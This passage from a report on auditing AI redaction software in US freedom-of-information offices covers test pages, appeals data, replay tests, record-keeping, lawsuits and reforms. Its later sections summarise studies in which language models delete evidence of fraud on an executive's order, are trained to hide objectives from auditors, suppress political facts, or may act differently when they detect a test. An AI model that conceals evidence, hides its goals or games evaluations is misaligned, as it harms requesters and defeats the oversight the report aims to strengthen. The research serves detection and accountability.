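An auditor can avoid the problem of a changing caseload by giving every office, or every version of the software, the same pages. Experts first agree which passages are exempt. The auditor then adds the pages to the normal queue, without marking them as a test, and measures how much of the releasable text is redacted. If one office redacts 5% of it and another 25%, the difference can't be due to the records.

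The experts' answers have to stay secret, and some of the pages need replacing each year. Otherwise a vendor could tune its software to the answers, and staff would start to recognise the pages. The Clinton papers are a poor choice because they have been on a public website for years, and a language model may have learned from them. The experts also have to update their answers, because advice that could have been harmful to release in March may be harmless to release by December.

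This method measures how an office performs on those particular pages. An office could do well on ordinary test emails and still black out everything about the cancelled grain elevator programme. A random sample of real redactions could reveal that if it included enough requests on the subject.

### Appeals and court rulings

Appeals already provide a second opinion on initial decisions. The Department of Justice reports that in fiscal year 2024 its own appeals officers upheld 1,291 initial decisions, partly reversed or sent back 76, and completely reversed or sent back 437. They closed another 673 appeals for other reasons, which can include a pending lawsuit or a duplicate appeal. Of the 1,804 appeals they decided, 28% favored the requester at least partly.

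The 28% figure does not show how many of the department's redactions are wrong. An appeal that leads to a further search counts as sent back even if every redaction was proper. But a decision counts as upheld if the appeals officer rejects the exemption the agency cited and finds another that fits.

The reversal rate on appeal can differ greatly from the true error rate because the people who appeal are not a random sample of requesters. Agencies received 32,059 appeals in fiscal year 2025, about two for every 100 requests they closed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contain a wrongful redaction. If 40 requesters appeal and agencies correctly reverse 20 of those decisions, the reversal rate is 50%, though the true error rate is 10%. The other 80 requesters with a valid complaint don't appeal, so they never find out that the redaction was wrong.

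Appeals figures also lag, because the number of overdue appeals more than doubled in fiscal year 2025, to 11,652, and many of that year's redactions are still awaiting review. The number of appeals rose 59% in one year, which might be an earlier warning of over-withholding. Most of them went to Homeland Security, where an auditor could check how many are about redactions and how many are about failed searches or procedural closures.

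The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) reverses agencies much more often. Its members come from the main security departments and the National Archives, and when an agency refuses a request to declassify a record, only the president can overrule the panel's decision. The panel released more text from 64% of the first 1,195 documents it decided, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*. By the end of fiscal year 2015 it had released more from over 1,800 of some 2,400 documents (Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017)), so the rate for documents after the first 1,195 must have been around 86%.

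The yearly results vary widely. The 2018 and 2019 figures come from a presentation by ISCAP (2019). The 2024 figures come from the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which runs the panel's daily work.

| Fiscal year | Documents decided | Declassified in full | Declassified in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
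| 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The numbers are small and one appeal can contain many documents, so agencies probably didn't become twice as careful in 2019 and then less careful again. The 33 documents for 2024 came from 14 appeals. On 31 August 2026 the panel released 38 documents from a single appeal, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*.

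The result also depends on whether the panel counts documents or pages. In 2024 it fully declassified 61% of the documents but only 32% of the pages, because the documents it declassified in part were much longer. Page counts are more informative than document counts but, like FOIA's figures for partial releases, they don't show how much text was redacted. The 258 pages that the panel declassified in part could be missing a few words or almost all their text.

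Selection is an even bigger problem here than with FOIA appeals. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports that a core group of researchers and historians has filed most of the appeals, and experienced requesters presumably choose records they have good reason to think are harmless. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that the panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. Many had never received an initial decision, so if the panel releases those records, it is not reversing an agency's decision.

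Time also makes secrets less sensitive. In 2024 the panel released in full a series of documents about US involvement in Laos in 1961 that had been entirely classified. The case number dates from 2014. The release doesn't prove that the agency was wrong ten years earlier, although keeping every word secret for more than 50 years looks excessive. The same caution applies to the records that the panel released about Taiwan's uranium enrichment programme, which had caused a secret dispute with Washington in 1977 (National Security Archive's *Interagency Panel Grants Archive Appeal, Also Releases 9/11 and Taiwan Documents* (2016)).

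The panel's high reversal rate shows that agencies often withhold classified information that other security officials are willing to release. But it is weak evidence about ordinary FOIA redactions, because only 0.21% of exemption citations are for classified information.

A court ruling carries more legal weight than an agency's decision on an internal appeal, but few requesters can afford to sue, and the annual reports have no category for redactions that a judge overturns. Counting judgments would also miss disputed text that an agency released before the judge ruled. An auditor would learn more by comparing the pages the agency first released with those the requester had when the lawsuit ended.

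### Pages released twice

When an agency releases a page again with fewer redactions, outsiders can see what it first withheld. A partisan newsletter post, Rational Ground's *Fauci & Co. hid their lies behind redactions*, describes several examples from emails about the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. In one, the 2021 FOIA release showed Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, thanking a colleague, but hid his next remark, that evolution of the virus in a laboratory belonged on the list of options. A later release, during litigation, showed the whole paragraph.

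The redaction is questionable but not obviously unlawful. Collins was giving an opinion while officials were still deciding what to do, so the deliberative process privilege might apply. But he was writing to Jeremy Farrar, who headed the Wellcome Trust, a charity outside the US government, so whether the message was internal is debatable. The agency would also have needed to identify a harm from releasing it.

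Another of the post's examples is harder to defend. The agency reportedly used Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information, to redact a sentence by Collins asking what animals an accidental laboratory infection might have involved. Nothing in the sentence looks commercial. But the reviewer may have typed the wrong exemption number, and an appeals officer who replaced it with Exemption 5 would have recorded the decision as upheld.

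The post also describes a 2017 report on biosafety at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that HHS redacted entirely. Senate staff later read the original and published a transcript beside the redacted version. A full redaction deserves suspicion, since the report probably contained some facts that HHS could have released separately. But Congress can see material that FOIA protects from the public, so the staff's access doesn't settle whether the report was exempt.

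Rational Ground chose these examples to support an accusation, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. It says the 21 deliberative redactions in one email thread were 5% of all deliberative redactions in the 2021 release, but elsewhere it counts only 139 in that release, which would make the share 15%. The comparisons need checking against the released pages before anyone relies on them. Part of its case compares how often scientific terms appear in two different sets of emails, not in two releases of the same pages, and the sets could differ for many reasons besides redaction.

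An agency could find such pairs by using software to match nearly identical pages in the records it has sent to different requesters, then list every line that is visible in one copy and blacked out in the other. If the agency made both releases at about the same time, at least one is probably wrong, though the mistake may have been to disclose too much. If the releases are years apart, the later one may show more because the risk has passed.

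A pair is most suspicious when the later copy shows less. For example, the safety agency might release a sentence to one requester in June saying that the inspections cost $2.1 million, then black out the same sentence for the reporter in September. Unless the June release was a mistake, it is hard to see what harm the redaction could still prevent.

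## Is the cause an error, an instruction or the system's own conduct?

Suppose an auditor has shown that the safety agency's software blacks out too much in emails about the cancelled grain elevator programme. The software may be bad at recognising exempt text. An official may have configured it to withhold more. Or the system may conceal embarrassing material without being told to. Errors are common in this kind of software, and officials sometimes press staff to keep records secret. There is much less evidence that a system might conceal records on its own.

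| Cause | What the figures should show | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the model | Wrongful redactions on many topics, including ones that embarrass nobody | An instruction so broad that it affects every topic |
| Instruction | A jump on the day the instruction changed, mostly on the subjects it covers | A model update, or a new kind of request, in the same week |
| The system's own conduct | More withholding when a record embarrasses particular people, with no instruction to explain it | A bias learned from past redactions, or an instruction that nobody disclosed |

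Delays should follow similar patterns. A sorting program that is bad at judging the size of requests would put both routine and sensitive ones in the slow track. An instruction to "escalate" all requests about the cancellation would slow only those requests, starting on the day it took effect.

A shortage of reviewers should also increase errors on every topic, because people in a hurry catch fewer of them.

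Real errors are rarely spread evenly, though. A classifier that has learned to associate "grain" with exempt text will make most of its mistakes on one subject, even if nobody intended it to. The auditor therefore needs an experiment as well as the figures.

### Running the same passage with a different name

A replay test checks whether a name changes the result. The auditor takes passages from real records and makes two copies of each that differ only in the agency, official or party they name. The system then processes both copies with the same model, instructions and settings.

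Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 passages that reflect badly on the person they name and makes two copies of each. One copy names a serving minister (in the United States, a cabinet secretary) and the other names a former minister. The system redacts 200 passages in both copies and 710 in neither. It redacts 60 only in the copy that names the serving minister, and 30 only in the copy that names the former minister.

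The 910 pairs with matching results say nothing about which name attracts more redaction, so the test uses the other 90. If the name made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would then occur about twice in a thousand trials. Statisticians call this McNemar's test, and a common version of the formula is

(|60 − 30| − 1)² ÷ (60 + 30) ≈ 9.3

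Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 less than 5% of the time.

In this example, the system redacts 26% of the passages when they name the serving minister and 23% when they name the former one. The effect is real but modest, and the true gap could plausibly be from about one to five percentage points.

A language model can also give different answers to the same text, so the auditor should run some passages twice without changing anything. If 6% of the answers change, that alone would produce about 60 mismatched pairs in 1,000, split roughly 30 to 30. The name would then account for the remaining 30 mismatched pairs.

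A small test is of little use here. With 100 pairs, the same effect would give a split of about 6 to 3, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven roughly half the time. Testing many names can produce false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 politicians and accepts any result that chance would produce only one time in twenty should expect about one, so it's better to choose the names in advance.

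The auditor also needs pairs of harmless passages, such as ones giving the date of a site visit. If these split 45 to 45 while the embarrassing ones split 60 to 30, the name affects redaction only when the record is embarrassing. If both sets split 60 to 30, the system redacts more around the minister's name whatever the passage says, which looks more like a crude rule about senior officials.

*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method to test nine tools that remove names from medical records. The researchers made 16,000 test notes by filling 100 templates based on hospital notes with names from 16 sets, which varied by gender, race, popularity and decade. Most of the tools had statistically significant performance gaps on most of these dimensions. On average, for example, the tools were better at recognising rare names of white people than popular names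 of Asian people.

These gaps look like errors, because they shrank when Xiao and colleagues trained two of the tools on more varied names and on clinical text. The tools also tended to miss names that have other meanings in English, so a tool might miss a minister called Price but catch one called Kowalski without anyone intending it. An auditor should therefore use several names for each role.

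The law can also justify a gap, since a serving minister's travel plans may be a security risk when a former minister's are not. A passage that names a serving minister is also more likely to concern an undecided matter, in which case the deliberative process privilege might apply. Stating the date of the decision in both copies would remove some of this difference. A blind re-review of the 60 passages could then show how many of the redactions the law allowed.

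If the second copy names a junior clerk, the clerk usually has a stronger privacy claim than the minister. Privacy should therefore often lead to more redactions in the clerk's copy, so extra redactions in the minister's copy would be especially suspicious.

### Finding the source of a gap

A replay test can show that a name matters but not why. The auditor can narrow down the cause by repeating the test with earlier versions of the model and its instructions.

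Suppose the safety agency's software begins in October to redact far more criticism of the agency's head. The vendor updated the model that month, and an agency lawyer edited the guidance file. The auditor runs the same 1,000 passages through all four combinations and gets these redaction rates:

| | September instructions | October instructions |
|---|---|---|
| September model | 10% | 24% |
| October model | 11% | 25% |

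The October instructions raise the rate by 14 percentage points with either model, while the October model raises it by one. The lawyer's edit therefore explains nearly all of the jump. The lawyer might have written "withhold criticism of the administrator", or a well-meant but clumsy rule about personnel matters. If the wording doesn't make the lawyer's intent clear, the auditor needs other evidence, such as emails about the edit.

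If the gap between names was the same in all four combinations and remained when the auditor removed the agency's instructions, it would probably come from the model. But that wouldn't show that the system was concealing anything. If past reviewers protected serving ministers more than former ones, a model trained on their decisions would do the same. The auditor could check by looking for the same gap in the training data.

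All of this depends on the agency keeping the right records.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings, including any cut-off | Running the system as it was on the day |
| Complete instructions, including the vendor's, with the date and author of each change | Matching a jump to an edit |
| The text and background information the model received | Ruling out a missing date or attachment |
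| Each suggestion, with its exemption and stated reason | Showing what the software proposed |
| Each human change and who made it | Showing what people added or removed |
| A timestamp for every step | Putting the events in order |

The released page alone doesn't show what caused a redaction. If it hides a sentence about the minister, the software may have suggested the redaction, or a supervisor may have added it an hour before release. HHS's redaction suite already handles suggestions, reviewers' edits and system logs, so keeping such records is feasible. Old models may be harder to keep. If an agency rents a model over the internet, the vendor may retire it before anyone complains, unless the contract requires the vendor to preserve a copy.

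### Pressure on the people who release records

Officials have reportedly punished staff for releasing records. In April 2025 a press-freedom group requested an intelligence assessment of Venezuela's links to the gang Tren de Aragua. The Trump administration had cited those links to justify deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law. Nextgov's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body* (2025) quotes the assessment's finding that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with" the gang.

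The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the assessment in May. A week later the director, Tulsi Gabbard, fired the two heads of the council that had written it. According to The Business Journal's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*, her office said they had opposed Trump but gave no examples.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Gabbard fires FOIA officials after FPF request makes headlines* reports that Gabbard later dismissed a FOIA official who had "facilitated" the release. Harper, who works for the foundation, has since said that two FOIA officers were dismissed. This is stronger evidence of pressure on disclosure than the council firings, because FOIA officers process requests and don't write intelligence assessments. But the foundation made the request and has an obvious stake.

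The Freedom of the Press Foundation also pointed out that the office had removed information from its FOIA website after the release. According to Pixel Envy's *FOIA Documents ‘Scrubbed’ From Intelligence Agency Website*, an official told Bloomberg that the removal had nothing to do with the assessment, and that another agency had complained about a different document, which the office had improperly posted during the Biden administration. This explanation may not be true, but it shows why timing alone is weak evidence of a cause.

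A case at Homeland Security is more relevant to software because it involves a dated instruction. On 3 December 2025 the department's Privacy Office reportedly ordered staff to label all future privacy threshold analyses "draft", "pre-decisional" and "deliberative". The analyses are forms that describe how a new government system uses personal data. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure* attributes this to a report in Wired, which also found that the department had removed several Customs privacy and FOIA officials who questioned whether such orders were legal.

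Harper writes that the department fired one Customs FOIA official for authorising the release of an analysis of Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to capture facial images and fingerprints. Under the new policy, even a signed analysis counts as a draft. Her account also draws on Wired's reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm the story.

If the order is real, redaction software could carry it out without anyone changing its settings. A model that treats the word "draft" as a sign of privilege would start redacting these forms in December. Redactions would jump suddenly for that one kind of document, and the auditor could confirm the cause by removing the labels and running the forms again. The order would also make AI in FOIA offices harder to investigate, because it was one of these forms, a privacy threshold analysis, that described how Customs's FOIA division uses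 RelativityOne, as FedScoop reported.

Customs plans to have employees review its AI redactions. That review is also a weaker safeguard if the employees know that a colleague lost their job for releasing too much.

### Would a model follow an order to hide evidence?

Some of the Customs officials reportedly objected to their orders, but an experiment from January 2026 suggests that many language models would not. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm. The models were told to obey the chief executive, protect the firm's profits and delete messages that could create legal liability. The messages showed an employee finding evidence of fraud, going to confront the chief executive and then calling for help, injured, from the basement. The chief executive told the model to delete everything the employee had sent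 that day.

Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model and classified all 160 responses by hand. Twelve models deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and seven of those did so every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. These models are all old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse.

The experiment is good evidence that some models will follow an improper instruction, but weak evidence that a model would conceal anything by itself, since both the standing instructions and the chief executive called for deletion. Concealment that followed a vaguer instruction would be harder to classify. If an agency told its software to "protect the department's reputation" and the software hid the cost of a failed programme, the official who wrote the instruction might truthfully say that they never asked for the cost to be hidden.

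### Do models conceal information without an order?

Most research on hidden objectives uses models deliberately trained to have them. These studies show whether auditors could find a hidden objective, but not how often one arises by accident.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit to the behaviour when asked. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was withholding information from users who might harm animals. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

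The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Its average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2% on the models with the most resistant training. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three out of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

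Withholding was easier to find than most of the other behaviours. The investigator, using chat alone, succeeded in 60 of 64 attempts to identify models that withheld information to protect animals. That is encouraging for FOIA, but a model that hid a few sentences about one official might be much harder to catch. The researchers warn that behaviours they implanted may be easier to find than ones that emerge more gradually in training.

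Knowing whom a model might favour makes a hidden preference only a little easier to detect. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that models trained to favour one politician were very hard to detect, and that detection rates rose but stayed low when the auditor knew which politician to test for. A FOIA auditor can often guess the name from who would be embarrassed by the records, but a replay test using the right name could still miss the preference.

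Models in ordinary use also withhold information on some subjects. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used six languages to ask 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. Some models refused to answer, while others left out or played down important facts. The gaps mostly suited the audience in the provider's home country.

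Counting refusals would miss much of this suppression. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. The study found other suppression by comparing the model's reasoning with its final answers, which sometimes left out what the reasoning had covered. A FOIA search tool could fail in the same way by reading an embarrassing email and then omitting it from the list of relevant records.

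This selective silence probably reflects choices by the developers or the laws they work under, so it is closer to a vendor's instruction than to the system's own conduct. But an agency that buys the model may not know about it. An auditor can check by running the disputed passages through other companies' models. *R1dacted* (2025) uses the term "local censorship" for topics that one model won't discuss but the comparison models will. If only the agency's model redacts criticism of the minister, the auditor should look closely at that model and its instructions. If all the models do, the passages may be exempt, or the models may share a bias.

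There is no publicly known case of an AI system in a freedom-of-information office concealing records for reasons nobody gave it, or of officials configuring one to obstruct requests. This is only mildly reassuring, because agencies don't publish the logs that would reveal either. The agencies themselves may not be required to check closely for such cases. As Marshall points out for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the White House budget office's 2025 memo on government AI does not list FOIA processing among the uses it presumes to be high-impact.

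### If the system can recognise a test

A model might redact less when its input looks like a test. Rivasseau asked the four models that had refused to delete evidence whether they thought the scenario was an evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 answered yes every time and GPT-5.2 seven times out of ten, while the other two usually refused to engage. But the question itself seems to have made the models more likely to treat the scenario as a test, so Rivasseau could not tell whether they had refused only because they recognised one.

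A capable model may also detect a replay test if the altered facts are impossible, such as when the auditor puts a former minister's name on an order signed last month. It is safer to choose passages that would make sense with either name and to mix them into the ordinary queue.

The auditor can also take 1,000 passages from the agency's logs that the system has already processed in real requests and run them again unchanged, with the same model, instructions and background information. If the system redacted 25% of them the first time and only 12% in the test, something about the test changed its behaviour, and an even split between the two ministers would no longer be good evidence that the name makes no difference.

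## Who can check the system, and what can they compel?

Replay tests, blind re-reviews and timing comparisons all need records that the agency holds. A requester in the United States can get a court to examine a particular redaction or search, but getting it to examine the software behind them is much harder. Government auditors have easier access to the software, but they can't order an agency to release anything.

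### Appeals and mediation

The reporter who asked about the grain elevator inspections would normally start by appealing to the head of the safety agency. The appeals officer can read the original emails and could ask for the software's log of suggested redactions. But an appeal covers only one response. Even if the officer restores the sentence about the $2.1 million, the rule that led the program to black it out can stay in the guidance file, and the next requester would get the same redaction. The agency could prevent this by sending every reversal to whoever maintains that file.

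The reporter can also ask the federal ombudsman, OGIS, to mediate. OGIS helps about 6,000 requesters a year with ten staff, according to the FOIA Advisory Committee. That is about 12 a week per staff member, which leaves little time to study an agency's software. OGIS can't force an agency to release a record. In 2022 the committee recommended exploring whether OGIS should be able to read withheld records privately and make binding decisions. OGIS has since tried and failed to get funding for a feasibility study.

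### Suing over one request

Few requesters sue. The FOIA Advisory Committee counts 997 new FOIA suits in 2025, about one for every 1,700 requests, and 65% of the suits went to the federal district court in Washington. Requesters sue most often because agencies miss the deadline.

A lawsuit can get the reporter a much fuller explanation than an ordinary response letter. Courts can require a Vaughn index (named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*), an itemised list of what the agency withheld and why. One entry might read: "Email of 3 March 2025, deputy director to administrator, third sentence. Exemption 5. Recommends when to end the programme, before the decision of 14 March. Release would discourage frank advice." The reporter could check the dates and argue that the claimed harm is too vague.

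Agencies seldom explain this much before a lawsuit. Foster (2026), in *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions*, calls the reasons they usually give boilerplate and argues that courts have neither the statutory nor the practical authority to demand better ones at that stage.

In the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Further Thoughts on FOIA's Future*, Baron suggests that language models may soon write more detailed accounts of why an agency withheld records, though he knew of no commercial product that could do so out of the box. Such accounts would help requesters decide whether to appeal. But a generated reason may not be the real one, so a judge shouldn't accept a machine-written index of withheld records without comparing some entries with the original pages.

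Judges can do that because they may inspect the unredacted records in private. This works well for 300 emails. For a release as large as HHS's main test, the judge would have to read a sample, which the court should choose at random instead of letting the agency pick.

In practice, judges often decide cases on an uncritical reading of the agency's sworn declarations, Ryan Mulvey writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Restoring Judicial Review Under the Freedom of Information Act*. Requesters can rarely contradict these declarations, because the agency has all the facts. The Justice Department also still argues that a court has no power to hear a case unless the agency improperly withheld records. Mulvey objects that this would make requesters prove their case at the outset, and three appeals courts have rejected the argument.

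The advisory committee cites an estimate that the government wins 90% of FOIA cases. Mulvey helped write that part of its report, so the two accounts aren't independent. The estimate also rests on works from 2002 and 2015. The committee's evidence on deference is stronger because the committee quotes the rulings. Courts give agencies extra leeway on national security and on information that agencies claim they compiled for law enforcement. Nearly half of all exemption citations in fiscal year 2025 were to two law-enforcement exemptions, so this leeway affects a lot of redactions.

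A court hearing a lawsuit over redactions may never examine the software. The judge decides whether the law protects the text, regardless of whether a lawyer's mistake or a badly set cut-off in the software caused the redaction. The court could order the agency to release the text without learning that the cut-off exists.

A suit over the search should reach further, because the agency has to show that its search method was reasonably designed to find all the relevant records. The reporter could ask where the ranked review stopped, how many rejected emails staff sampled and how many of those were relevant. If the agency's declaration left these figures out, a judge would have good reason to find it inadequate.

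### Suing over a practice

An agency can often end a dispute over one late request by sending the records. But a "policy or practice" claim asks the court to stop the agency from treating other requests the same way.

The magazine Mother Jones and its parent organisation, the Center for Investigative Reporting, brought such a claim against HHS in November 2025. According to MediaPost's *Center For Investigative Reporting Sues Department Of Health And Human Services*, they want the records sought in three requests, a declaration that HHS's persistent delays violate FOIA, and an order to end the practice. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

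Mother Jones' *Why We're Suing RFK Jr* (2026) gives HHS's average turnaround as 490 days but does not specify which requests that covers. The magazine's reporters had received none of the documents they requested about a Massachusetts school that uses electric shocks on disabled children, a government report on gender dysphoria, and the health secretary's interest in "wellness farms" and the psychedelic ibogaine.

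The article attributes the delay to the administration's staff cuts, but the request about the school was more than 18 months old when the article came out. The magazine must therefore have filed that request before the cuts of 2025, so the cuts can't explain the first part of the wait.

Another suit against HHS gives a better idea of how such a claim might fare. According to the court's opinion in *CREW v. CDC* (2026), HHS used to have separate FOIA offices in eleven of its divisions, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). HHS closed the CDC's office, and the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) sued in April 2025.

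Law&Crime's *Trump-appointed judge allows lawsuit challenging FOIA office closure to move forward* reports that Judge Timothy Kelly declined in June 2025 to order HHS to provide enough staff. On 31 March 2026 he dismissed a claim under another statute but let the policy-or-practice claim proceed, and he refused both sides' requests for judgment without a trial. After almost a year, CREW had won only the right to continue its case. Still, the ruling confirms that requesters can challenge how an agency runs its FOIA work, and that courts have "broad" and "flexible" powers to remedy a violation.

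This type of claim seems the most promising way to challenge software. An instruction to treat all discussion of budgets as deliberative is clearly a practice, since the program applies it to every request. A court that found the instruction unlawful could order the agency to delete it. But it is hard to get enough evidence to start. The reporter might need to find several other requesters whose plain cost figures the agency had also blacked out, and then ask the court for access to the instructions.

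Winning a lawsuit over delay could also make redactions worse. If a court ordered HHS to answer a fixed number of requests each month, the easiest way to comply with few staff would be to accept the software's suggestions with less checking. The judge could reduce that risk by also requiring HHS to have outside experts re-read a random sample of its redactions.

### When a court lets the agency wait

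An overloaded agency can ask the court to pause a suit while it works through its queue. Lawyers call this an *Open America* stay, after a 1976 case. According to the FOIA Advisory Committee, one of the judges in that case thought it "dubious and problemful" to excuse the Justice Department because it had too few staff.

Courts still grant these stays. On 23 October 2026, a judge in Washington renewed the Food and Drug Administration's stay for six months in a case about whooping cough records, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*. The case number dates from 2024.

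Automation could help either side in such a dispute. An agency could cite its new redaction tool as proof of reasonable progress on its backlog, which the law requires it to show if the workload was predictable. A requester could reply that if the agency expects the software to cut processing times significantly, it should need less extra time. The judge should ask how many requests the agency cleared from the backlog by answering them and how many it closed without an answer.

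### Could a requester get the instructions and logs?

The reporter could file a FOIA request for the software's own records. The agency would probably resist, and the likely arguments differ by record.

| Record | Ground the agency might cite | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's instructions to the software | Exemption 5, if a lawyer wrote them or someone labelled them "draft"; Exemption 7(E), if they reveal law-enforcement techniques | Rules in daily use are no longer advice before a decision, and the agency can black out the sensitive lines |
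| The vendor's instructions and the cut-off | Exemption 4, as confidential business information | A cut-off that the agency chose didn't come from the vendor |
| The log of suggestions and reviewers' changes | Exemption 5, plus whatever exemption covers the quoted text | The agency can separate dates, exemption codes and outcomes from the text |
| Accuracy tests | Exemption 5, as an internal evaluation | Error rates are facts, which the agency can usually separate from opinions |

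The agency might claim the deliberative process privilege for the program's suggested redactions in the log, because they are recommendations made before a decision. The privilege seems a poor fit, since it exists so that officials can speak freely, and publishing a program's suggestions won't make the program more cautious. The claim would be stronger for comments that reviewers added.

The reporter might also argue that the agency should have published its instructions without waiting for a request. FOIA requires agencies to post staff manuals and "instructions to staff that affect a member of the public". A file that sets out what a program should redact looks very similar to those instructions, though the agency could reply that a program isn't staff.

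If the reporter won that argument, the remedy would depend on where the case was heard. The appeals courts that cover New York and California let a judge order an agency to post such material online for everyone, as the FOIA Advisory Committee explains. The appeals court in Washington allows relief only for the person who sued. Since most FOIA suits are in Washington, several requesters might have to sue separately for the same file.

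FOIA gives access to existing records and doesn't oblige an agency to create new ones, so a court can't order the release of a log that no longer exists. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, or the agency overwrites its instructions each time it changes them, the reporter will get nothing useful. FOIA also doesn't entitle the reporter to have the agency run a replay test.

Government auditors are better placed to check the system. Each large agency has an inspector general, an internal watchdog with a legal right to see the agency's records, and the Government Accountability Office has broad access across agencies. Either could collect the instructions and logs and run the tests. But both can only recommend changes, and the committee describes the Accountability Office's FOIA audits as infrequent and without a consistent schedule.

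### The rules for government AI

Federal policy could require agencies to test the software before any dispute arises, but the White House budget office's 2025 memo leaves FOIA processing off its list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Marshall, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls this omission a mistake. An agency could still decide that its own tool is high-impact, though Homeland Security did not.

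Adding FOIA to the list would require agencies to do some testing and monitoring before and after launch, which would help only if they did it properly. Venzke of the ACLU told FedScoop that both the Biden and Trump administrations had set policies for testing government AI, but that he had "not seen significant advancement". Agencies could also test only for missed identifiers, as HHS did in its published check, so the rule would need to require them to measure and publish a false-positive rate for each exemption.

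The Justice Department could issue guidance more quickly than Congress could change the law, but as of 30 September 2026 it had issued none on AI in FOIA work. The department also defends agencies in court, so requesters may not see it as neutral.

The department could at least add questions about redaction software to the reports that agencies already file each year. This would cost very little, but the questions might not last. In 2025 the department asked agencies which of the advisory committee's recommendations they had carried out, but it dropped the question in 2026.

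### What the reform proposals would cost and miss

Several proposals would give outsiders more means of checking the system. None has a reliable cost estimate, so the costs below are only the main expenses, without amounts.

| Proposal | Main cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers and tests (Knight First Amendment Institute) | Staff time to rate and test each use; a later launch | A tool that does well on average but badly on one sensitive subject |
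| A record-keeping protocol for the software | Programming, storage and human checks | The real cause of a redaction, if the log holds only the model's stated reason |
| AI agents for the whole process (Baron and Wilczek) | New software connected to many record systems; continued human review | A misreading at the start that affects every later stage |
| Public request logs (FOIA Advisory Committee) | Little, because agencies already hold most of the data | How much text the agency withheld and whether software was involved |
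| A specialised FOIA court (FOIA Advisory Committee) | New judges and staff | Everyone who never sues |

Marshall uses the European Union AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. He would rate each part of FOIA work separately, reduce the most severe risks and set limits that no agency may cross. He would then test whether the software serves the law's aims, for example by checking whether a new search tool speeds up responses. The agency would need to measure recall at the same time, because a search that misses more records can also produce faster responses.

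The record-keeping protocol would make the software save its search terms, list every record system it searched and write a Vaughn entry for each redaction. The software would also have to redact a copy rather than the original. This last rule may be the most useful, since nobody can re-review a redaction without the original text. The protocol would be much stronger if it also required everything an auditor needs for a replay test.

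Baron and Wilczek base their case for AI agents on volume. The National Archives holds 634 million White House emails and has opened less than 1% of them to the public. An archivist reviewing 1,000 emails a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 2,500 years to read them all. Without automation, the public will probably never get most of these emails. The argument is weaker for the reporter's 300 emails, which a person can read in a few days, and it doesn't show that software can judge foreseeable harm.

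Publishing request logs is the cheapest proposal. Most agencies already post some kind of log, and their tracking systems generally contain the committee's 13 fields. The committee has recommended publishing logs over successive terms since 2018, which suggests that cost isn't the main obstacle. Congress could add the missing review dates and word counts to the fields, along with the version of any software that suggested redactions.

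The committee's proposal for a FOIA court is more ambitious. In 2021 Judge Trevor McFadden complained that his court in Washington had 991 active FOIA cases, almost a quarter of its civil docket. The proposal would move FOIA cases to newly appointed judges who are experts in access to information. These judges would repeatedly see declarations about the same software, so they might learn which questions to ask and notice when two agencies described one product differently.

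The committee could not agree whether every FOIA case should have to go to the new court. A single court would make rulings more consistent, but requesters who live far away might not be able to afford to use it. The judges and officials whom members interviewed were enthusiastic, but only two were judges, and both had an obvious interest in reducing their caseload. A cheaper option would be to revive a 1974 rule requiring courts to give FOIA suits priority. Congress repealed it in 1984, and bringing it back would delay other cases.

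Changing the exemptions would matter even if nobody sued. Most of them don't require an agency to consider the public interest in a record. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *It's time for Congress to reform FOIA* (2026) proposes that agencies and courts weigh that interest against the government's interest in secrecy. An official's warning about dust in a grain elevator might then be releasable even if the deliberative process privilege covered it. This would also make redaction harder to automate, because the program would have to take into account why the public might care about a record.

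### A regulator that can give orders

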